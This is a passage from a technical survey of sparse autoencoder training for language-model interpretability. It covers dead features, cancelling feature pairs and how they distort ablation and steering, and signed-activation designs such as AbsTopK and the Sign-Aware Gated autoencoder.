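Anthropic reports that the pre-act loss was extremely helpful in reducing dead features, but gives no death rates and says it has not extensively tested its choices one at a time. The tanh penalty, the wide window, the initial biases and the long ramp for $\lambda_S$ could each also affect how many features die.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran the clearest independent test of the whole recipe, training JumpReLU autoencoders with Anthropic's method on their synthetic data, which had 50 underlying features and a true L0 of 11. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. This is useful when the true L0 is unknown, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pre-act loss on dead features.

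SAELens now supports both versions of JumpReLU. Its documentation recommends Anthropic's tanh penalty with the pre-act loss, and describes the tanh version as a bit easier to train, though it has more settings to choose. The original version ideally needs at least 2 billion tokens. If L0 has not started to fall by the end of a run, the documentation suggests widening the window and possibly raising the initial threshold.

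That advice is consistent with how the threshold gradient works. A narrow window contains few pre-activations, so each threshold gets a gradient from only a small share of the data. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained for 8 billion tokens, which was long enough for their thresholds to converge. Shorter runs may need the wider window even if their features aren't dying.

Neither version has made simpler designs obsolete. The SAELens documentation lists BatchTopK and JumpReLU as state of the art and Gated, TopK and L1 autoencoders as legacy designs. *SynthSAEBench* found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well on synthetic data. BatchTopK needs no trained thresholds or pre-act loss, but it relies on AuxK or a similar term to revive dead features.

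One could test the pre-act loss directly by training the same autoencoder with $\lambda_P$ at zero and at several positive values, keeping the initial biases fixed and adjusting $\lambda_S$ to hold L0 constant. One would also need to check whether the extra live features reduce the error, since the loss can keep useless features firing.

### Penalising a low firing frequency

A designer can also set a minimum firing frequency directly. Farrell tried this in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, a post written soon after Anthropic's tanh experiments of February 2024. It estimates the frequency $s_i$ of each feature from a batch of $B$ inputs with a smooth approximation and adds two terms to the reconstruction error:

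$$s_i \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{\text{batch}} \frac{f_i}{f_i + 0.2}, \qquad \lambda_0 \sum_i s_i + \lambda_{\min} \sum_i \max\!\big(0,\; \log_{10} s_{\min} - \log_{10} s_i\big).$$

The first term approximates L0 and pushes frequencies down. The second pushes up any frequency below $s_{\min}$. Farrell set $s_{\min}$ to one in 100,000 and $\lambda_{\min}$ to $10^{-6}$.

A single batch of 4,096 inputs is too small to measure such a low frequency, because one firing in the batch is already a frequency of about one in 4,000. Farrell therefore takes the value of $s_i$ from an average over many training steps and its gradient from the current batch.

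The minimum is firm. The slope of the two terms with respect to $s_i$ is

$$\lambda_0 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{s_i \ln 10} \quad \text{for } s_i < s_{\min}.$$

With $\lambda_0 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$, the upward push just below the minimum is nearly 900 times as strong as the downward one, and it grows as the feature fires less often. Consistent with this, the number of features in Farrell's histograms drops sharply near a firing rate of one in 100,000.

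The experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The table compares some of the results with those of an autoencoder that Joseph Bloom had trained with an L1 penalty and ghost gradients. The post does not give the number of tokens used to count dead features.

| Training | L0 | Squared error | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and ghost gradients | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| Frequency terms, $\lambda_0 = 3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
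| Frequency terms, $\lambda_0 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| Frequency terms, $\lambda_0 = 9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

At a similar L0, the new loss left far fewer features dead and gave a lower error. It changes the sparsity penalty as well as adding the minimum, so the comparison doesn't show how much the minimum contributed. Farrell does report that removing the minimum led to many more dead features and a much larger error, but leaves open whether the term substantially improves the autoencoder or merely avoids dead features.

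This penalty prevents deaths more readily than it reverses them. It acts on activations, so with a ReLU it gives no gradient to a feature that is inactive on the whole batch. If a feature still fires occasionally, the penalty strengthens those activations and can keep the feature from dying. The activations are labelled "post-GELU" in the post. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a slope that is not exactly zero for negative inputs, so it could let some gradient through to inactive features. At high learning rates, Farrell saw very rare features jump back to high firing frequencies, almost as if they had been resampled.

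A fixed minimum firing rate also works poorly for rare concepts. If a concept occurs on one token in a million, its feature can reach one firing in 100,000 only by firing on nine wrong tokens for every right one. The pre-act loss tends to have a similar effect, but it balances at a lower firing rate and holds features to that rate less strictly, because the full slope of the sparsity penalty acts on a feature that fires too often.

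## Why features cancel each other

A feature that fires regularly can still be wasted if another feature cancels it. The squared error doesn't penalize this because it depends only on the sum of all contributions. Two large contributions that nearly cancel give the same error as one small contribution equal to their sum. Whether training avoids such pairs depends on the sparsity penalty and the encoder.

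### Large contributions, small sum

As an illustration, suppose activations may be negative and two features have the decoder vectors $(0.995, 0.1)$ and $(0.995, -0.1)$. Both vectors have length one and point in almost the same direction. With activations 5 and −5, they reconstruct the input $(0, 1)$:

$$5\,(0.995,\, 0.1) - 5\,(0.995,\, -0.1) = (4.975,\, 0.5) + (-4.975,\, 0.5) = (0, 1).$$

The pair of features has an L1 of 10 and an L0 of 2. A dedicated feature with the decoder vector $(0, 1)$ gives the same result with an activation of 1, so its L1 and L0 are both 1. Each feature in the pair contributes almost entirely along the first coordinate, where the input is zero.

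The more similar the two decoder vectors are, the larger the activations must be. With second coordinates of 0.01 and −0.01, the pair needs activations of 50 and −50.

Features can cancel even when activations are restricted to non-negative values. If the second decoder vector is $(-0.995, 0.1)$ instead, an activation of 5 makes the same contribution as −5 did before. The first section's opposite pair, with decoder vectors $d$ and $-d$ and activations 5 and 4, is the extreme case. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all allow such pairs. Hedging can cause milder cancellation, and contributions to different layers can also cancel in architectures that write to several layers.

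### What each penalty charges for cancellation

The table compares the dedicated feature with the two signed pairs. The tanh penalty uses $A = 1$ and $B = 5$ as before, but now acts on $\lvert f \rvert$. The L1 and L0 penalties have a coefficient of 1.

| Penalty | One feature at 1 | Pair at 5 and −5 | Pair at 50 and −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| tanh | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
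| TopK | 1 of $k$ places | 2 of $k$ places | 2 of $k$ places |

Only the L1 penalty grows with the size of the cancelling contributions. The other penalties depend on the number of active features, not on how strongly they fire. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the ReLU encoder from an L1 penalty, JumpReLU from an L0 penalty and TopK from a fixed limit on L0, so the same comparison applies to these three designs.

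L1 also makes a cancelling pair a poor substitute for a missing feature. If the pair has activations $a$ and $-a$, its loss on the input $(0, 1)$ is

$$(1 - 0.2a)^2 + 2\lambda a,$$

which is lowest at $a = 5(1 - 5\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair reconstructs only half of the input, while a dedicated feature would reconstruct 95%. The pair falls silent when $\lambda$ reaches 0.2, but the dedicated feature survives up to 2.

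However, L1 penalizes more than cancellation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, with non-negative activations and unit-length decoder vectors, the L1 norm of the activations is at least as large as the length of the reconstruction. The two are equal only if every active decoder vector points in the same direction as the reconstruction. The L1 norm therefore exceeds this length even when two active features are perpendicular and each represents a real concept, which is why L1 also encourages absorption.

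If activations can be negative, the penalty must use their absolute values. A penalty on their plain sum would be zero for activations of 5 and −5. Two features with decoder vectors $d$ and $-d$ could also both have an activation of $-t$. Their contributions to the reconstruction would cancel exactly, but their activations would sum to $-2t$, which would lower the loss without limit as $t$ grew. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) avoids this by penalising a feature's gate for exceeding its threshold in either direction.

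### Can training remove an existing pair?

In the earlier example of a non-negative pair, the decoder vectors are $d$ and $-d$ and the activations are 5 and 4. Lowering both activations by $t$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged and reduces L1 by $2t$. If the encoder can produce the activations 1 and 0, the L1 penalty therefore lowers both until they reach those values, which leaves only one feature active and removes the cancellation completely.

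The other sparsity methods give almost no push in this direction. The slope of the tanh penalty is nearly zero at activations of 4 and 5. In a JumpReLU autoencoder with an L0 penalty, the penalty has a gradient only for pre-activations close to the threshold, and those of cancelling features may be far above it. TopK has no penalty term, so the loss has no gradient when the reconstruction is already perfect.

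Switching off the weaker feature would free one of the $k$ slots under TopK, but it would raise the squared error from 0 to 16. The error would return to zero only once the stronger feature's activation had fallen from 5 to 1. Another feature might make better use of the slot, but it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss while it is outside the top $k$. A fixed $k$ can therefore leave a cancelling pair in place even though a better solution exists.

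Cancellation also depends on the encoder. In the non-negative version of the first illustration, both features could have the encoder vector $(0, 5)$, which gives each an activation of 5 on the input $(0, 1)$. This vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each decoder vector. If each feature's encoder vector had to equal its decoder vector, both activations would be 0.1 and the pair could not reconstruct the input.

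Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analyse this constraint. They consider two active features with tied weights (identical encoder and decoder vectors), unit length and no biases. If $\rho$ is the cosine between their decoder vectors, a small gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ on half the squared error changes its square by approximately

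$$-4\eta\,\rho^2\,\lVert f_i d_i - f_j d_j \rVert^2.$$

When two tied features fire together, each measures the input without correcting for the other, so any overlap between their directions causes an error. Training therefore pushes them towards perpendicular directions. This result covers one input and two active features, but in the paper's experiments with 40 active features, interactions between features also weakened after an early peak.

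Tying the encoder and decoder weights made reconstruction worse in TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, but adding a learned bias recovered most of the loss. The unexplained variance was 8.3% with untied weights, 11.8% with tied weights and no bias, and 8.6% with tied weights and a bias. Tying also prevented most dead features in JumpReLU autoencoders. The share of features that never fired on 2 million test tokens was 17.62% with untied weights, 0.48% with tied weights and a bias, and 0.02% with tied weights alone.

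### Opposite features that take turns

Two opposite decoder vectors do not show that features cancel, because the features may never fire on the same input. Suppose their encoder vectors are opposite too:

$$z_1 = w \cdot x + b_1, \qquad z_2 = -w \cdot x + b_2, \qquad z_1 + z_2 = b_1 + b_2.$$

If two ReLU features have opposite encoder vectors, $w$ and $-w$, both can be active only if $b_1 + b_2$ is positive. Activations of 5 and 4, for example, would require the biases to sum to 9. If the biases are zero or negative, one feature fires when $w \cdot x$ is strongly positive and the other when it is strongly negative. Strong cancellation therefore requires either large positive biases or encoder vectors that respond to the same inputs even though the decoder vectors are opposite.

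Alternating pairs are common among features that fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) scores each feature by multiplying its encoder and decoder cosine similarities with every other feature and taking the largest product. A score near 1 means that another feature has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Two near copies would also score highly, but the paper found none. Most features that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

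Sun and colleagues interpret a pair of opposite features as one signed direction that a non-negative dictionary has to split in two. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, which feature of a pair was active often changed with the topic. In one document, one feature fired on facts about a casino and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. Sun and colleagues also removed the directions of all frequently firing features from the network's vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned almost no features that fired so often, which suggests that the directions come from the network.

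This score does not measure cancellation. A pair of features with an encoder cosine of 0.9 and a decoder cosine of −0.9 could cancel strongly, but the product is −0.81, so the pair would not count toward the score.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows why even an L1 penalty favours alternating pairs. If the data vary along a single line and activations are non-negative, the best dictionary needs at most two features, and if it has two, they point in opposite directions. Under a weak penalty, one feature is enough if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs; otherwise, the decoder bias sits at the median and each side has its own feature.

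For example, suppose a variable is spread evenly between −5 and 5. A single feature that measures the distance from −5 has an average L1 of 5. Two features that measure outwards from zero, one in each direction, have a combined average L1 of 2.5. These two features never fire together, and each fires on at most half of the inputs. Dorrell points out that this matches the frequently firing features found in language models, which are active on no more than about 50% of tokens.

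Opposite directions can also represent unrelated concepts, rather than opposites like "hot" and "cold". A network may store two rare concepts in opposite directions to save space. In an experiment with known underlying features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found a dictionary feature that was the closest match for two opposite underlying features when the sign of the cosine was ignored. It fired on every sample of one and on no sample of the other. Wieciech and colleagues had raters judge what the two sides of a feature represent without knowing which design it came from. The raters rarely found an opposition they could name, either in the signed design or in the others tested.

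### A measure of cancellation

A simple measure compares the total length of the contributions with the length of their sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \lVert f_i d_i \rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_i f_i d_i \big\rVert}.$$

$R$ is 1 if every contribution points in the same direction, 9 for the opposite pair with activations 5 and 4, and 10 for the signed pair with activations 5 and −5.

But perpendicular features raise $R$ as well, although they don't cancel. The length of a sum of perpendicular vectors follows Pythagoras' theorem, so $n$ equally strong ones have a total length of $n$ and a sum of length $\sqrt{n}$. With 64 active features, $R$ would be 8 without any cancellation. Squaring the lengths solves this problem:

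$$C = \frac{\sum_i \lVert f_i d_i \rVert^2}{\big\lVert \sum_i f_i d_i \big\rVert^2}.$$

| Active features | $R$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 equal, perpendicular | 8 | 1 |
| 64 equal, same direction | 1 | 0.016 |
| $d$ and $-d$, at 5 and 4 | 9 | 41 |
| Signed pair, at 5 and −5 | 10 | 50 |

Values of $C$ above 1 mean that contributions oppose each other more than they reinforce each other. A value near 1 can still hide cancellation if some features reinforce each other while others cancel. The denominator shows why:

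$$\Big\lVert \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert f_i d_i \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The last sum has a positive term for each pair that reinforces and a negative term for each pair that opposes. These terms can offset each other, so it is safer to sum the positive and negative ones separately.

### How much cancellation is there in trained dictionaries?

Few direct measurements exist. Costa and Tolooshams summed the positive (reinforcing) and negative (cancelling) terms separately for TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, and reported each sum as a share of the average squared length of the reconstruction. In autoencoders with free encoders, the two sums together came to roughly 40–50%, ignoring signs, and the positive terms exceeded the negative ones by about 15–25 percentage points. The negative terms alone therefore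 came to between 8% and 18%.

On average, features in these dictionaries reinforced each other more than they cancelled, with $C$ at about 0.75 to 0.85. The totals do not show whether the cancellation came from a few severe cases or many slight overlaps. Most of the results come from a single training run per design.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found much stronger cancellation in one part of the dictionary. On some tokens, a few coordinates of a language model's internal vectors take extremely large values. As a result, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied lies along one direction, the first principal component. A single feature could represent this direction, but TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 64 typically used between 38 and 106 features that each pointed only partly along it. Some had a squared cosine of only about 0.01 with it,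 the same as between each feature and its target in the non-negative illustration.

The paper measured $C$ for features that were unusually well aligned with the main direction, after removing that direction from their contributions. This left only the perpendicular components, which the features have to cancel between them. $C$ ranged from 1.93 on Gemma-2-9B to 456.6 on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.89–0.99 for equally large random sets of features. This is good evidence of severe cancellation around a dominant direction, but it doesn't show that cancellation is common elsewhere in a dictionary.

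Cancelling features also take up active slots that other features could use. On tokens with extreme values, about 63 of the 64 active features in the autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with the main direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back to the output freed these slots. This lowered the reconstruction error outside the main direction by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% on the other models tested.

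An L1 penalty should favour one well-aligned feature over many cancelling ones. The paper tested this by adding an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. The share of the 50 most important features that reappeared with a different random seed rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47, and the error outside the main direction hardly changed. On Pythia-1.4B, a coefficient of 0.1 raised the share from 10% to 94% with almost no increase in error, but a coefficient of 10 cut L0 to about 8 and more than doubled the error.

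However, more reproducible features are only indirect evidence that L1 removed the cancellation. With the penalty, the number of GPT-2 features partly aligned with the main direction rose from 65 to 1,307, and such features still made up 73% of the top 50. Measuring $C$ again at each penalty strength would show whether L1 removed the cancellation.

In a GPT-2 experiment without an L1 penalty, initializing one feature along the main direction cut the median number of partly aligned features from 65 to one. But it also raised the unexplained share of the variance outside that direction from 0.149 to 0.165.

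### Misleading ablation results

Researchers often estimate a feature's importance by setting its activation to zero (ablating it) and measuring how much worse the language model predicts text. Cancellation distorts this estimate. In the non-negative illustration, ablating one feature of the pair raises the squared error from 0 to 25, because nothing now cancels its partner's sideways contribution. Ablating both raises the error only to 1, so each feature looks 25 times as important as the two together.

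*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether this happens in real models. For the 50 most important features, it removed only the part of each contribution that lies outside the main direction. This did 88–100% as much damage as fully ablating the features on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. We can conclude little about cancellation from this result alone, because most of each feature's contribution lies outside the main direction anyway. On Gemma-2-9B, where cancellation was weakest, the figure was 107%.

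Comparing separate removal with joint removal is more informative. On Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the sideways parts of the 50 features one at a time raised the model's loss by a total of 5.07 nats per prediction (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing all 50 at once raised it by only 1.98 nats. The separate increases need not add up exactly to the joint one, but cancellation would produce a gap in this direction.

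Replacing an activation with another typical value from the same feature disturbs the balance less than setting it to zero. On GPT-2, 83% of the 50 features ranked highest by this method reappeared with a different seed, compared with 5.5% for ordinary ablation. On Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did, so this method doesn't solve the problem for every model. A simpler fix for an existing dictionary is to leave features aligned with the main direction out of the ranking. With those features excluded, 77.5–96% of the top-ranked features reappeared.

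### Attribution and steering

Attribution methods estimate how much each feature contributed to an output without removing it. A common method multiplies the activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the reconstruction, feature $i$ receives

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot g).$$

Suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate, so $g = (1, 0)$. The two features in the non-negative illustration then receive attributions of 4.975 and −4.975. These correctly sum to zero, because the input is zero in that coordinate, but each feature viewed individually appears to have a strong influence on the output. Ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions would put both near the top.

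On Qwen-2.5-7B, none of the 50 features ranked highest by this method reappeared in autoencoders trained with other seeds. When the main direction was kept out of the dictionary, 94% reappeared.

Steering means changing a feature's activation to alter what the model writes. Raising one activation in the non-negative pair from 5 to 10 adds $(4.975, 0.5)$, about ten times as much in the unwanted direction as in the intended one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by changing five features chosen from the 50 most important. With the ordinary ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the features aligned with the main direction raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. On Gemma-2-2B, steering worked in 64–65% of cases with or without the exclusion. Cancellation was therefore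 one obstacle on the first three models, but the low success rates suggest that others remained.

Strengthening one feature in an alternating pair while its opposite is active introduces cancellation. Sun and colleagues therefore removed both features' directions from the network's vector before adding the one they wanted. Wieciech and colleagues found that a single signed feature could steer a model in both directions, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative features could not.

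## Sparse autoencoders with signed activations

Most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative activations, so a feature can add its decoder vector to the reconstruction but never subtract it. Two recent designs also allow negative activations, so that one feature can represent a concept and its opposite. AbsTopK selects features by the absolute value of their pre-activations, and the Sign-Aware Gated autoencoder lets features in a Gated autoencoder take either sign. Both designs change how features die and add another way for features to cancel.

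### For and against negative activations

Sparse autoencoders descend from classical sparse coding, which used signed coefficients. Sparse coding minimised the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_i |f_i|$, which penalises positive and negative values equally. Zhu and colleagues argue that the sign carries meaning. If "king" and "queen" lie on opposite sides of one direction, a dictionary with non-negative activations needs two features for that direction, or it loses one side.

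Signed features make the dictionary smaller but do not make the activations on each input sparser. In the earlier example of a variable spread evenly between −5 and 5, one signed feature replaces two opposite non-negative ones and has the same average L1 and L0 as the pair. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if a fraction $p$ of features come in opposite pairs, the required width falls from $H$ to $H(1 - p/2)$. Their design adds three parameters per feature, so in 2,048 dimensions it saves parameters overall once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%.

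Some of these pairs seem to result from requiring activations to be non-negative. Dorrell notes that the opposite pairs Sun and colleagues found disappeared when the autoencoder's activations could be positive or negative.

The main argument for keeping activations non-negative is that a signed feature has two sets of activating inputs to interpret instead of one, and the two need not be related. Suppose a signed feature represents two equally common concepts that never occur together, with directions of length one and a cosine of $c \le 0$ between them. Wieciech and colleagues show that the best single direction misses a share $(1 + c)/2$ of their squared length. This share is zero if the directions are exactly opposite, a quarter if $c = -0.5$ and half if they are perpendicular. It depends only on the angle between the directions, so two unrelated concepts stored in opposite directions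 fit one signed feature as well as "hot" and "cold" would.

Non-negativity also prevents features with nearly parallel decoder vectors from cancelling, although features with opposite decoder vectors can cancel under either rule.

### From a penalty to a nonlinearity

Zhu and colleagues published AbsTopK in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026. They derive it, along with the usual nonlinearities, from classical sparse coding. For a fixed dictionary, the task is to find the activations $f$ that minimise

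$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(f),$$

where $R$ is a sparsity penalty. The proximal gradient method repeats two steps. The first moves $f$ down the gradient of the squared error. Starting from $f = 0$ with a step size of 1, this gives $z_i = d_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})$. The second, called the proximal step, accounts for the penalty by choosing

$$f = \arg\min_{f}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f - z \rVert^2 + \lambda R(f).$$

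A sparse autoencoder stops after one round and replaces the first formula with a learned encoder vector and bias. The first step then computes the pre-activations, and the second applies the nonlinearity.

Three choices of $R$, each combined with the condition $f \ge 0$, give the three common designs:

- With an L1 penalty, each feature minimises $\frac{1}{2}(f - z)^2 + \lambda f$. The solution is $\max(0, z - \lambda)$, a ReLU with a shifted threshold.
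- With an L0 penalty, keeping a positive $z$ costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $\frac{1}{2}z^2$. The feature stays active if $z$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is a JumpReLU.
- With a limit of $k$ active features, the best choice is to keep the $k$ largest positive values, which is TopK.

In all three cases, non-negativity is a separate condition from sparsity. Without non-negativity, dropping feature $i$ adds $\frac{1}{2}z_i^2$ to the objective whatever the sign of $z_i$, so the best $k$ features to keep are those with the largest $|z_i|$. AbsTopK keeps these values with their signs.

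The table illustrates the rules for pre-activations of 3, −4, 1 and −0.5, with $\lambda = 2$ and $k = 2$.

| Penalty | Activations with $f \ge 0$ | Activations with either sign |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −2, 0, 0 |
| L0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, −4, 0, 0 |
| At most $k$ active | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 3, −4, 0, 0 |

The derivation does not show that AbsTopK finds the best sparse description, because a single round starting from zero treats each feature as if no other were active. Only later rounds would correct for overlapping decoder vectors.

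### AbsTopK on language models

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. They gave each dictionary 16 times as many features as the input had dimensions, and set $k$ to about a tenth of the input dimension, between 51 and 256. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than the other two at most sparsity levels.

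They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The table shows scores averaged over the eight layers, and higher is better for every test. The unlearning test measures how well dangerous biological knowledge can be removed while preserving other abilities. RAVEL tests whether changing one fact, such as the country a city is in, leaves related facts unchanged.

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Layers where AbsTopK was best |
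|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Avoiding absorption | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Spurious correlation | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 |
| Targeted deletion | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 |
| RAVEL | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Probing | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 |

AbsTopK scored highest in 40 of the 48 comparisons, and its description in the conference slides as "best or near-best" is fair. Its lead was clearest on the spurious correlation and targeted deletion tests. However, Wieciech and colleagues left both out of their own evaluation because a 2026 audit had cast doubt on the tests' reliability.

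A further experiment compared steering with sparse autoencoders to steering with difference-in-means, a supervised method that finds a concept's direction by subtracting the average vectors of two labelled sets of examples. AbsTopK came close to this method without using labels. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, it raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.3 to 75.9. Difference-in-means reached 80.6 on HarmBench and 75.8 on MMLU, and TopK reached 78.2 and 75.2. On the other three layers tested, difference-in-means scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench, while AbsTopK matched or slightly exceeded it on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs, so these small gaps are weak evidence that either method is better.

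The comparison with TopK also doesn't control for the number of directions each dictionary can write in. At the same width, an AbsTopK dictionary has twice as many, because each feature can add or subtract its decoder vector. This may explain some of its advantage. A fairer test would give the TopK dictionary twice as many features.

### A gate with two sides

Wieciech and colleagues ran such a test in May 2026 with their Sign-Aware Gated autoencoder. Like the original Gated design, it uses one path to decide whether a feature fires and another to set its activation. Both start from the input's projection onto the feature's own decoder vector:

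$$t_i = d_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}), \qquad \pi_i = \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i.$$

The gate value $\pi_i$ determines whether the feature fires and with which sign. The activation function, called Bi-Jump-ReLU, is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; g_i^+ t_i + b_i^{\mathrm{mag}}) & \text{if } \pi_i > \delta_i^+ \\ -\max(0,\; -g_i^- t_i + b_i^{\mathrm{mag}}) & \text{if } \pi_i < -\delta_i^- \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

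The feature's activation is zero in the dead zone between the two thresholds. With both thresholds at 0.5, the gains $g_i$ and scale $\alpha_i$ at 1, and the biases at zero, projections of 0.8, −0.8 and 0.3 give activations of 0.8, −0.8 and 0. Signed soft thresholding, the L1 solution from the previous table, would shrink the first two to 0.3 and −0.3.

The sparsity penalty charges the gate for the distance by which it passes either threshold:

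$$\lambda \sum_i \big[\max(0,\; \pi_i - \delta_i^+) + \max(0,\; -\pi_i - \delta_i^-)\big].$$

An auxiliary reconstruction uses these same distances, with their signs, as activations and passes them through a frozen copy of the decoder. As in the original Gated design, the auxiliary term is needed because only the sparsity penalty would otherwise train the gate. When Wieciech and colleagues removed the term, 98% of features were dead on one layer of Pythia-1B and only about two fired per token, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Varying the term's weight between 0.3 and 3 barely changed the results.

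The separate thresholds add no expressive power. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, are equivalent to two thresholds of 0.5 with $\beta_i$ raised by 0.2. Using one gain for both signs also did no harm, so Wieciech and colleagues recommend a single threshold and a single gain per feature.

### Half as many features

On synthetic data with 128 two-sided directions, a Sign-Aware dictionary of 128 features had a squared error of 0.00996, the same as a Gated dictionary of 256 features and well below the 0.01298 of a Gated dictionary of 128. Signed soft thresholding with 128 features had a higher error than the Sign-Aware dictionary, 0.01109, because its L1 penalty shrank the activations. These data are the best case for signed features, since every direction has two sides. In a harder test, with 16 opposite pairs crowded into a plane, single features represented fewer than 5% of the pairs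 when two or more pairs were active together.

The language-model experiments used the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The table gives the share of dead features at an L0 of about 64, averaged over three seeds. The Gated figures are calculated from the published differences. The last column compares the variance explained by the Sign-Aware dictionary and by the Gated dictionary twice its size.

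| Site | Gated, 32,768 | Gated, 16,384 | Sign-Aware, 16,384 | AbsTopK, 16,384 | Difference in $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | 74% | 48% | 0.2% | 0% | +0.016 |
| Pythia, attention | 92% | 83% | 57% | 16% | −0.008 |
| Pythia, residual stream | 54% | 2% | 0% | 0% | +0.0005 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | 82% | 52% | 0.1% | 0% | +0.022 |
| SmolLM3, attention | 94% | 89% | 32% | 0% | −0.007 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | 57% | 5% | 16% | 0% | −0.001 |

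The smaller signed dictionary reconstructed the inputs about as well as the larger Gated one and had far fewer dead features. But the larger dictionary was a weak baseline. On Pythia's MLP output, only about 8,600 of its 32,768 features were alive, barely more than in a Gated dictionary half its size, while the Sign-Aware dictionary had about 16,350 live features. A Gated dictionary with a better remedy for dead features might have done much better. All designs were trained on only about 58 million vectors, with dead features resampled every 12,500 steps. Wieciech and colleagues do not state how many tokens they used to count dead features.

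Dictionaries with more live features did not always explain more of the variance. On SmolLM3's attention output, the Sign-Aware dictionary had about six times as many live features as the larger Gated one but explained slightly less of the variance. On Pythia's MLP output, AbsTopK with 32,768 features had no dead features but explained only 67% of the variance, compared with 71% for the Gated design and 74% for the Sign-Aware design. AbsTopK also used a separate encoder, while the other two encoded with their decoder directions, so the signs are not the only difference.

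### A collapse and the threshold reset

At full width, with 32,768 features, the Sign-Aware autoencoder failed to reconstruct the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, its average $R^2$ was −0.006, slightly worse than predicting the mean for every input, while the other designs reached at least 0.99. In the worst run, replacing the model's vectors with their reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.15 to 10.25, close to the 11.76 from replacing them with zeros.

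The thresholds stayed frozen for the first 80,000 training steps. In the runs behind these results, the error typically jumped within eight steps after the thresholds were unfrozen. Wieciech and colleagues then tried 12 new runs with different freezing periods and auxiliary weights, and all of them collapsed.

No run collapsed when resampling a dead feature also reset its thresholds to their initial values, but most runs without these resets collapsed. Without a reset, a resampled feature gets new weights but keeps the thresholds learned for the old ones. The table combines all recorded runs at this site, including early pilots. A run counts as collapsed if its final $R^2$ was below 0.5 or its error often exceeded ten times the earlier level, and as degraded if its error rose less severely.

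| Features | Thresholds reset | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | No | 64 | 0 | 20 |
| 16,384 | No | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 32,768 | Yes | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 16,384 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 56 |

This is good evidence that resets prevent collapse in the smaller dictionary, where 48 of the 56 stable runs were full length. The evidence is weaker for the larger dictionary because the records for all 16 of its runs with resets cover at most half the usual training length. The groups also differ in other settings, and none of the 12 new tests included runs with resets. The collapse seems specific to this site, since the other five sites were stable without resets.

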